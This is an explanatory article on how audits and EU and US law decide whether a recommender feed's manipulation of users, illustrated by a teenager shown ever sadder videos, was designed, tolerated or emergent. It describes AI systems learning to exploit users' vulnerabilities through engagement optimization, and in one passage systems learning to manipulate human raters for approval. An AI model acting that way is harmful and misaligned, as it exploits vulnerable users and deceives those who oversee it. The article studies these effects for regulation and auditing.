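# Designed, Tolerated or Emergent: How Algorithm Audits Establish Why a Platform Manipulates Its Users

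## How a feed can come to manipulate people, and the three possible findings

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of an online platform sees. Its most familiar product is the social media feed, the stream of posts or videos people see when they open the app. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, count these systems among the most pervasive and influential AI systems in the world, because more than half of humanity uses social media and internet users spend over two and a half hours a day on it. An algorithm audit investigates what such a system does to its users. The platform's own staff, a regulator or outside researchers can carry it out.

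Some audits find that a feed manipulates people, meaning that it influences them by bypassing or impairing their ability to decide freely and with the relevant information. A regulator or court will then want to know why. Someone at the company may have intended the influence, the company may have known about it and let it continue, or the system may have learned it in training while everyone involved was trying to improve something else. These are very different accusations, although the user sees the same videos in every case.

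### How the software picks a post

Platforms use different systems, but most large ones follow the same basic steps, according to Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence's *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom. The software takes everything on the platform and removes what breaks the moderation rules. From the rest, it selects candidates the user may like, ranks them by predicted interest, and then adjusts the order slightly, for example to separate near-identical clips.

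X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes the ranking step easy to follow. As X (2026) describes it, candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the whole platform, where a model searches for posts that match the user's history. Another model then estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of fifteen actions on each candidate: like it, reply to it, linger on it, follow its author, mute its author, report it and so on. A weighted sum of those estimates gives the post its score:

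score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

The w's are ranking weights, numbers that people set. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The size of each weight matters a great deal. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reported that an earlier version of the code, which Twitter released in 2023, gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 27 and a reply that the author answered 75. A 2 per cent chance of a reply (0.02 × 27 = 0.54) was therefore worth slightly more than a certain like (0.5). If angry posts draw more replies, they will do well under such a formula even if nobody at the company wants to promote anger. Platforms also adjust the weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter had already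 changed the published file once when that analysis appeared. An auditor therefore has to ask which weights applied on the day in question.

X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system. The code still lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and removes spam and gore at the end. These are hand-set rules, which people wrote and which apply regardless of what the model predicts. Most of the ordering, however, comes from learned behaviour, meaning patterns the model learned from data and no one wrote down. Someone who searches such code for an instruction to show sad videos to sad people will probably not find one, but that is very weak evidence that the feed does not do so.

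A feed could still come to manipulate a fifteen-year-old who has had a bad week. She stops on a video about loneliness and watches it to the end. She presses nothing, but the system logs the viewing time. The model now assigns a higher probability to her finishing similar videos, so they score higher and she sees more of them. Before long, most of the new data about her concerns sad videos, because those are most of what she has been shown.

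Knott and colleagues see this loop as the basic technical worry about recommender systems. The system selects items based on its existing picture of the user and then learns from the user's reactions to them, so it can end up confirming that picture and narrowing the feed. People also tend to engage with whatever is near the top of a list, which makes this worse. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown the narrowing clearly in theoretical work, and users' small existing leanings, such as a readiness to share posts that express moral outrage, may grow with each round of updates. It is less clear how often this happens to real people. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence cite studies in which design choices led users from benign to increasingly harmful content (the "rabbit hole"), but also researchers who think this happens mostly to users already inclined to seek out such content.

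### Engagement as a stand-in for what people want

A system's objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to increase. Ideally the objective would be something like the feed's value to the user, but no log file records that. Platforms instead record engagement, which includes clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. They also have a commercial reason to record it, since session length and return visits represent attention that they can sell to advertisers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out in an essay on algorithmic feeds.

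Engagement is thus a proxy, and it can diverge from what it is meant to measure. People click on impulse and regret it, which is why the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) urges platforms to use surveys and stated preferences as well. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Ranking by stated preference instead reduced angry and partisan content, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement helps to keep users over the long term and is not always bad for them.

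Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, because hard optimization favors cases in which the measure and the real goal diverge. The teenager's viewing time can rise because the videos interest her or because she feels too low to put the phone down, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that deployed systems have plausibly already learned simple forms of manipulation. Its evidence is that companies have had to intervene to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their systems had been promoting them. The researchers concede that other users' behaviour, and supply and demand for such content, could explain at least part of the pattern. The time span of the objective also matters, because a single recommendation cannot make anyone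 addicted, but a system that optimizes over many steps could change a user gradually. Even a model that predicts only the next click may come to do this if staff repeatedly retrain and adjust it and keep whichever version earns the most.

### Designed, tolerated, emergent

A harmful influence is *designed* if the company chose the feature, rule or objective to produce it. It is *tolerated* if the company did not intend it but knew of it, could have reduced it, and let it continue. It is *emergent* if it arose from optimization and the company neither intended it nor knew of it.

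How an effect arose and what the company knew or wanted are separate questions. Engineers can establish how it arose from code, weights and training runs. The evidence for what the company knew or wanted is in its people's memos, test results and decisions. Whether an effect comes from hand-written code or a trained model therefore doesn't settle whether it was designed, tolerated or emergent. The teenager's feed could fit almost any combination of answers to the two questions.

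| How the effect arose | The company wanted it | The company knew, could have reduced it, and did not | The company neither wanted it nor knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote a rule | Designed: staff boost sad videos for users in a low mood, to keep them watching | Tolerated: staff boost videos that viewers finish, discover that this favours sad ones, and keep the rule | No name among the three: the rule has a side effect that nobody noticed |
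| Training produced it | Designed: staff choose viewing time as the objective because they have seen low moods lengthen sessions and want to exploit that | Tolerated: a test shows the model deepening low moods, and staff leave the objective alone | Emergent: the model picks up the pattern and nobody looks |

So a learned effect can be designed, but only if the company chose the objective for the sake of the harmful influence. Wanting people to stay longer is not quite enough. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said in 2017 that its makers had knowingly set out to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology" and to take up as much of users' time as possible. This is strong evidence that they aimed to capture attention. Yet the philosopher Michael Klenk, who quotes the remark, thinks any such intention is only tenuously connected to the actual influence on an individual user. An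 auditor would want evidence tying the choice of objective to low moods, or at least to the weakness that the videos exploit, before calling the teenager's sad videos designed.

The finding must also change as the company learns more, even if the code stays the same. Suppose the pattern begins in January, an internal researcher reports it in June, and the company has done nothing by December. The effect was emergent until June, and it became tolerated once the company had had a reasonable time to respond.

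The three labels do not cover an unnoticed side effect of a hand-set rule, or an effect that the company knew about but could not reduce. The second case is probably rare. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence stress that platforms can lower the risk to users by changing particular design choices, without giving up recommendation altogether. A company may also be to blame for an "emergent" effect. If it did not know about the effect because it never checked, it may have been negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.

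### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether an emergent effect can be manipulation if nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. In their view, manipulation harms the person's process of deciding, so it does some harm even when it is for that person's own good.

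Much of this definition fits the teenager. Her low mood is a vulnerability, and although she knows that she is watching sad videos, she does not know that her own pauses led the feed to show them. The requirement of intention is harder to apply. Susser and colleagues mention a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an alleged ability to detect when young users felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements. A company that did act on such a capability would meet the definition. If a model learns the same correlation by itself, it is hard to say whose intention it was, so only a designed effect clearly counts.

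In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could intend to manipulate users. Philosophers dispute whether a company has intentions beyond those of its members, and its public statements are poor evidence of them because it controls what it says carefully. A harm may have been foreseeable for the company as a whole even if no individual employee could have foreseen it. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial.

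A definition of manipulation that drops intent altogether covers too much. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling the ex-partner he used to drink with and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but has plainly not manipulated him. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* therefore proposes counting an influence as manipulation only if its tendency to bypass reasoning helps explain why it occurs. The stranger's resemblance to the ex-partner isn't explained by its effect on Daniel. The sad videos, however, are in the teenager's feed because such videos hold viewers like her, so they qualify even if no engineer intended to manipulate her. Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain a deep neural network's output. That seems right for a single recommendation,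 but less so for a pattern across thousands of users, where an auditor with access can change the system's objective and see whether the pattern goes away.

Klenk also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. The counterexamples in *(Online) Manipulation* include a father who openly guilt-trips his daughter into cancelling a holiday, and an expert in online marketing who sees exactly why baby advertisements are following her but begins to doubt her decision not to have children anyway. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would end whenever the target saw through it, and educating the public would too easily become the remedy. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they call the attempt at covertness central and treat the target's unawareness as the mark of success. Klenk's point still matters for audits, because a teenager who has read the platform's explanation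 of its algorithm and keeps scrolling is no better off for having read it.

On Klenk's earlier account, influence is manipulative when it is careless, meaning that the manipulator aims at an effect and disregards whether the chosen method reveals to the target any reasons for going along. This account requires someone with an aim. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renames carelessness "indifference" and replaces the aim with a function, which a recommender system can have whatever its designers intended. The teenager's feed functions to keep her watching, and its selection of videos doesn't depend on whether she has good reason to watch them. The feed is therefore manipulative on this account, whether the manipulation is designed, tolerated or emergent. A feed that shows football clips to a cheerful teenager for the same purpose is apparently manipulative too. That result is easier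 to accept because Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself, but it means an auditor still has to prove harm.

Carroll and colleagues set out four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ, rather than offering a single definition. These dimensions work fairly well as a checklist for the sad videos.

- *Incentives.* Would the behaviour raise the system's reward in training? They suggest drawing a diagram of causes from the system's choices to its reward and checking whether any path runs through the user's state of mind. Training that rewards only the next view can favour showing sad videos to a girl who is already sad; training that rewards weeks of viewing can also favour keeping her sad. An incentive does not show that the system acts on it.
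- *Intent.* This means intent in the system, not in its designers, whom Carroll and colleagues expressly decline to excuse. A system has it if one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One sign would be that the feed switched to videos about break-ins of mood by another route, say break-ups, once loneliness stopped working, though a model that merely tracked her attention might do much the same. No agreed measure exists.
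- *Covertness.* The teenager surely knows that an algorithm picks her videos. She does not know what it has inferred about her, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Asking her is an imperfect test, because the question itself may prompt a yes.
- *Harm.* Would she have been better off without the influence? Teenagers' moods change anyway, so the answer depends on the comparison: a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. None is neutral. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often.

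Graff prefers to leave the word "manipulation" open. On this view, online influence is wrongful if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This doesn't require proof that a particular user lost control of her choices, just as exposing people to asbestos is wrong even before anyone develops cancer. It is enough that the company knew or should have known of the risk and took no steps to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar legal option. One can impute an intention to an AI system from its designers, its product or its user, or set intention aside and ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. For the teenager's feed, that means asking what the company could have foreseen about fifteen-year-olds and viewing time, and from what date.

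## Establishing what the law requires to be proved

Legal rules differ in whether foresight, knowledge or intention matters, so an auditor has to choose a rule before deciding what evidence to collect. Some rules require only proof that the teenager's feed impairs her choices. Others also require proof that the company was careless, and serious criminal offences usually require proof that somebody meant to do it. An auditor who chooses late can spend months looking for an incriminating memo that the rule doesn't require, or measure the feed's effect accurately but lack the evidence of intent that a prosecutor would usually need.

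Most of the relevant rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which governs online platforms in the EU. Services with at least 45 million monthly users there have extra duties, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces directly.

### Interfaces that distort choice

Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms to design, organise or operate their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach doesn't depend on intent, so emergent effects can breach the article as well as designed ones. Although the word "manipulates" might seem to imply a purpose, the second half of the rule does not, and *DSA Recital 67*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, describes "dark patterns" as practices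 that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect".

The auditor has to prove that an interface has a material effect on choice. The DSA defines an interface as any software, including apps, which seems broad enough to cover a feed. But the recital's examples mostly concern how a service presents options, such as making one button more prominent, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, or making cancellation much harder than signing up. A platform could argue that picking videos is the service itself and that Article 25 covers only the controls around it. The article applies more clearly to autoplay and endless scrolling than to a ranking formula.

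Article 25(2) may cause more trouble because it exempts practices already covered by EU data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on unfair selling since 2005. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* argues that the directive already prohibits interfaces that use big data and behavioural traits to make people stay longer. If that is right, the teenager's feed could fall outside Article 25 because an older law forbids it, and an auditor who relied on Article 25 alone would lose the case.

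It is therefore sensible to prepare a case under the directive too. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care one can reasonably expect of a trader, and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. Neither condition requires intent. Article 11 also requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which draw on this case law, add that it is enough to prove that the practice could change consumers' behaviour, even without proof that it did.

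Under the directive, a trader's foresight matters in one situation. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. Foreseeability should not be hard to show for an app with many fifteen-year-old users.

### Duties to look for harm

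Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply only to the very large services, and they concern diligence. Under Article 34, a company must diligently identify and assess "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include actual or foreseeable negative effects on minors, public health, elections and people's mental well-being, and the company has to consider how its recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting the recommender system. (Article 34 does mention "intentional manipulation", but this refers to outsiders who game the service, for instance with fake accounts.)

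These articles suit emergent effects well, because failing to look for a risk is a breach. Suppose nobody at the company noticed that low moods were lengthening sessions. Under Article 34 the auditor would need to show that the risk was foreseeable, and that the company's assessment ignored it or dismissed it without adequate testing. The useful evidence is the assessment, its supporting documents and the research available at the time. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A company that tested properly and found nothing has a good defence, even if a better test later finds the effect.

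Under Article 35, the auditor mainly has to find out which measures the company could have taken, what they would have cost, and why it turned them down. A tolerated effect is likely to be a breach, since by definition the company knew of it and could have reduced it. But the company could argue that reducing it would not have been "reasonable" or "proportionate", for example because the only effective measure would have hidden posts from users seeking support.

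Article 28 adds a similar duty for nearly all platforms that minors can use, including ones far below the 45 million threshold. These platforms must take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. This duty is also a standard of conduct, so an auditor can apply it without asking what anyone intended.

### When a breach can lead to a fine

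The Commission can find a breach of the DSA and order the company to end it without proving fault. But Article 74 allows fines, of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, only if the company committed the breach "intentionally or negligently". The Commission first imposed such a fine in December 2025, against X.

The leading case on those words concerns Deutsche Wohnen, a property group with about 163,000 homes, which kept tenants' personal data in an archive that, it said, did not allow deletion. After two inspections, the Berlin data protection authority fined it €14,385,000 under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But German law allowed authorities to fine a company only for the wrongdoing of an identified person in a leading position. A Berlin court asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR permitted this restriction and whether a fine required any fault.

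In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authority must establish that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but does not have to identify a guilty individual. The company meets that condition if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law. It is responsible for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management did nothing and knew nothing.

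This test comes from competition law, where the rules on fines also use the phrase "intentionally or negligently". The Court cited *Schenker*, a 2013 case about Austrian freight forwarders who had agreed on prices after lawyers told them that their arrangement was lawful. They could still be fined, because the test concerns whether they were aware of what they were doing, not whether they knew it was illegal. A platform that knows its feed keeps distressed teenagers watching by showing them content that worsens their distress can't defend itself by saying that it thought this was legal. It can also be liable if nobody there knew, provided the signs were so clear that it could not reasonably have missed them, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

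*Deutsche Wohnen* is about the GDPR, so applying it to the DSA is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since Article 74 uses the same words and the Court had already extended the test by analogy from competition law to data protection. How to apply the test is less clear. The law firm Heuking (2023) pointed out that the Court did not explain how to establish a company's intent or negligence separately from the conduct of any individual. This is a problem if a model has learned the harmful pattern and each employee's own work looks reasonable.

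The timing of the evidence can determine how much of a breach can lead to a fine. In the earlier example, a pattern begins in January and an internal researcher reports it in June. The Commission could find a breach of Article 25 from January onwards. A fine is straightforward for the months after the report, once the company has had a reasonable time to respond. To support a fine for the earlier months, the auditor needs evidence that the company should have noticed the pattern sooner, such as complaints, published research or a warning in its own dashboards.

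Fault is probably easier to prove under Article 34 than under Article 25, where proving it means showing that the company was in a position to know how its feed was affecting people. The conduct in question under Article 34 is the company's own risk assessment, and a company can hardly be unaware of what it left out of a document it wrote. Article 34 is usually the better place to start if the harm looks emergent and the auditor wants a case that can support a fine.

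### Techniques that a system learns by itself

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule and higher fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

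Because the rule uses both "purposefully" and "effect", it is unclear whether it covers a feed that learned by itself to exploit low moods. Such a feed seems to fall outside the rule if someone has to use the technique on purpose, but inside it if an effect is enough.

The European Commission takes the second view in its guidelines. It defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those "designed or objectively aim[ing]" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, so the purpose can belong to the technique rather than to a person. The prohibition therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", such as one that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or one that learns to win approval from human raters by manipulating them. The Commission reads the words "objective, or the effect" to mean that intent is sufficient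 but not necessary. The objective can even be one that the system pursues implicitly and nobody programmed.

As an exception, a system does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental". One plausible test is whether the behaviour helps the system score well on its objective. By that test, showing sad videos because they keep sad viewers watching is not incidental, but an occasional chance run of them would be.

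The exception also makes the company's care relevant. Under the guidelines, it matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as when a user becomes depressed because of private events unknown to the provider. A platform would use that example in the teenager's case, since her bad week began off the platform. The auditor would reply that the feed responded to her mood and prolonged it, and that the company could have tested for this. So although the Commission rejects an intent requirement, its version of the prohibition is quite close to a negligence standard.

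The Commission's reading seems the better one, because the text expressly separates objective from effect. If a court required human purpose, "effect" would add little for manipulative techniques, since people who purposefully manipulate others nearly always want to change their behaviour. But the Commission's reading makes "purposefully" nearly redundant. The guidelines themselves call for a narrow interpretation of the prohibitions, given the size of the fines, and they do not bind the Court of Justice. A court might therefore take "purposefully" more literally, so it would be prudent for an auditor to also gather evidence that the company chose or kept the technique.

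For a fifteen-year-old, Article 5(1)(b) may be more promising. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances, again with the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour and a likelihood of significant harm. It does not contain the word "purposefully". The guidelines treat exploitation as "objectively making use" of the vulnerability and do not require separate proof of an impaired ability to decide. Being under 18 qualifies as a vulnerability, but loneliness by itself would not, because anyone can be lonely. Intention still has some relevance. The guidelines contrast "deliberate" addictive design features with the legitimate pursuit of engagement. In a passage on poorer users, they do not automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation, but they do if the provider knows of the unlawful discrimination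 and the likely significant harm and fails to correct it, which is close to what an auditor would call tolerated.

Under both prohibitions, the threshold of significant harm will exclude many feeds. One of the guidelines' examples of a harmless system is a music service that infers its listeners' emotions and matches songs to their moods, "while avoiding excessive exposure to depressive songs". The teenager's feed differs from the music service on that last point, so evidence about how many sad videos she saw, for how long, and whether the platform had any limit on them would matter a good deal.

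Later changes have left this interpretation in place. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, followed in July 2026. Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the package added prohibitions from 2 December 2026, which the guidelines do not cover. It mentions no change to Article 5(1)(a).

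### American consumer law and criminal offences

The nearest American equivalent to these consumer rules is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Neither test generally requires intent. In the teenager's case, the argument would be about whether she could reasonably have avoided the injury by closing the app. Evidence that she did not know what the feed was responding to would help show that she could not.

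As in the EU, punishment requires more than a breach. The Federal Trade Commission must show actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" to obtain civil penalties for violations of its trade rules. This resembles the test in *Deutsche Wohnen*.

Criminal law usually requires more to be proved. American wire fraud, for example, requires a scheme to cheat people out of money or property and an intent to defraud them. An emergent effect cannot meet that requirement, and a tolerated one rarely would. Even a feed designed to exploit low moods might not meet it, because hours of attention are not obviously property. Some offences in some countries require only recklessness or negligence, so a prosecutor has to check the particular offence. A finding of manipulation under the DSA or the AI Act does not by itself establish a crime. The European Commission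 notes that the AI Act's prohibitions can overlap with crimes such as fraud and coercion, but can also cover practices that are not crimes.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would close the gap left by the DSA's exemption and apply to every trader with an online interface. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so the auditor would no longer have to prove a separate lapse in professional diligence. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover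 for the most widespread breaches.

Two other changes would help in a case like the teenager's. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the draft clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind consumer law protects, and that personal circumstances can make a consumer vulnerable, as can belonging to a category such as the young. The circumstances would have to be serious enough to impair judgment, which a single bad week may not be. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and a separate one on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

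The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions when it appeared, and its rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. An auditor examining a feed today can use the proposal as a guide to where the law is heading, but can't base a finding on it.

### Whether intent should matter

There is a good case for leaving intent out of the legal test. A teenager who loses evenings to a platform suffers the same harm whether an engineer planned the manipulation or it emerged from a model unplanned. Intent is also hard to establish, and the company holds the evidence. Worst of all, requiring intent would reward companies for not investigating what their systems do. Some reformers therefore want the law to judge conduct alone. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, proposes a duty of "digital professional diligence",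 which a company would breach by exploiting its advantage over users or their vulnerability. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, would go further and make traders prove that their services are fair.

On the other side, *Dark Patterns* (de Posson, 2023) argues that regulators should keep enough flexibility to assess "the real impact and intention behind a practice" case by case. This is not very convincing when the question is whether there was a breach. An order to change a feed protects users and doesn't condemn anyone, so there is little reason to delay it until a motive is proved.

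The case for considering intention is stronger when authorities decide how to respond to a breach. A fine is a punishment, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* the Court reasoned that EU legislators had not thought fines without fault necessary to protect people well, since authorities could still issue warnings, reprimands and orders. Liability for negligence already gives companies most of the incentive to search for hidden harms that fines without fault would provide, because a company that fails to check for a foreseeable harm is at fault. Fines without fault would extend punishment only to harms that no reasonable check would have found, so they would mostly punish bad luck.

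The right remedy also depends on the cause. If staff chose an objective in order to exploit low moods, changing one ranking weight will not achieve much. They can find another way to do the same thing, so an order would have to forbid the aim and check for substitutes. If nobody knew about the manipulation, a new objective and regular tests may be enough. If managers knew and did nothing, the order should also cover how the company handles internal warnings. The auditor may therefore need evidence about intent even when the breach can be proved without it.

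| Rule | State of mind required | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | None | The interface materially impairs users' choices; the exemption for consumer and data protection law does not apply |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | No intent; a lack of diligence is enough | Risk assessments and tests; what was foreseeable; measures the company could have taken |
| DSA, Article 74 (fines) | Intent or negligence | A breach, plus dated evidence that the company knew or could not have been unaware |
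| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | None for an order to stop | A likely effect on the average consumer or group member; under the general test, a lapse in professional care |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Disputed; no human intent, according to the Commission | A manipulative technique, impaired decisions and likely significant harm; foreseeability and safeguards; if possible, proof that staff chose or kept the technique |
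| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No intent, according to the Commission | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation; distorted behaviour; likely significant harm |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Generally none; actual or implied knowledge for civil penalties over rule violations | Substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, or a misleading practice |
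| US wire fraud | Intent to defraud | A scheme to obtain money or property, and proof of what particular people intended |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposal only) | None in the proposed prohibition | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers |

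## Getting access to the evidence under the Digital Services Act

The company holds most of the evidence about the teenager's feed, including the model, the results of experiments on it and staff messages about them. The DSA provides several ways to get this material, depending on who is asking. The Commission can demand internal emails, while a university researcher can only apply for data, and a consumer group mostly has to work with what the company publishes. The routes also differ in whether they provide evidence of the harmful effect, its cause or what the company knew.

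| Route | Who can use it | Effect | Cause | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 67) | Commission | Yes, from the company's data | Yes, from past experiments | Yes, from emails and test reports |
| Interviews (Article 68) | Commission, if the person agrees | Little | Sometimes, from engineers | Yes |
| Inspections (Article 69) | Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orders to open and explain databases and algorithms (Article 72) | Commission | Yes | Yes, usually the best route | Some, from logs and version histories |
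| Data and explanations for supervision (Article 40(1) and (3)) | Commission and the national authority where the company has its EU base | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Risk assessments and supporting documents (Articles 34 and 42) | Commission and national authority; the public gets an edited version of the reports | What the company chose to measure | Sometimes | Yes, with dates |
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | A firm that the company hires | If the firm runs tests | If the firm looks for it | Some, in the firm's working papers |
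| Non-public data (Article 40(4)) | Researchers whom a national authority has vetted | Yes | Sometimes, from experiment results | Little |
| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Partly | Rarely | No |

### What the Commission can demand

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission has the strongest powers, which it can use against very large online platforms and search engines. Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine, joined that group in August 2026. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most smaller platforms.

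The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 67. A company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one issued as a formal decision. It can be fined up to 1 per cent of its turnover for giving false or misleading information in reply to either. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the Commission had sent 58 requests by January 2026, 15 of which had led to formal investigations. The most common subject was risk assessment, followed by recommender systems.

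To use a written request well, the Commission has to know what to ask for. If it asks for "documents on user well-being", it may receive several thousand pages of policy. It would do better to ask for the results of every experiment in which staff changed the weight given to viewing time, broken down by age, and the names of everyone who received those results. The results would be evidence of cause, and the names would be a first step towards proving who knew about them.

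Under Article 68 the Commission can interview anyone who agrees to talk, such as a former engineer. Under Article 69 its inspectors can enter the company's premises, copy records and require staff to explain how the algorithms work. Article 72 allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts and make the company keep relevant documents. An order to keep documents is worth making early, because a platform that retrains its model every few days may no longer have January's version in December. The order should expressly cover old model versions and training data, since a company could argue that these are not "documents".

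Article 72 refers to access and explanations, so it is less clear whether the Commission can make a company run a new experiment, such as removing viewing time from the objective and checking whether the sad videos disappear. Experts with access to a testing environment might be able to run the experiment themselves.

### Risk assessments as dated evidence

The yearly risk assessments, and the supporting documents that companies must keep for three years, are useful mainly because they have dates on them. A company that describes a risk in its 2024 report cannot claim in 2026 that it did not know about the risk.

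The Commission used the reports in this way in December 2026, when it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These findings formally state suspected breaches, and the company may still reply. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) points out that Meta had identified the risk and that the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. If the findings stand, this is good evidence that Meta tolerated the risk. An auditor could look for the same pattern in the teenager's case, such as a paragraph about repeated exposure to sad videos that reappears each year with no new measure to address it.

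Omissions from a report are harder to interpret. Companies write these reports knowing that a regulator will read them, so a company that leaves low moods off its list of risks may still have noticed the problem. The supporting documents, especially drafts and test results, are likely to be franker.

Outsiders see less of the evidence than the Commission does, and they see it later. X sent its first risk assessment to the Commission in September 2023, and a journalist asked for a copy two weeks later. The Commission refused, to protect X's commercial interests, according to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Companies must eventually publish their reports, but they may remove confidential information first. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which analysed the first three rounds of reports in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*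 (2026), doubts that the reports in their current form can provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

### How the yearly audit works

Article 37 requires each very large service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not choose a firm that has sold it other services connected with the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and the fee may not depend on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and also forbids the company to influence the auditor's choice of methods.

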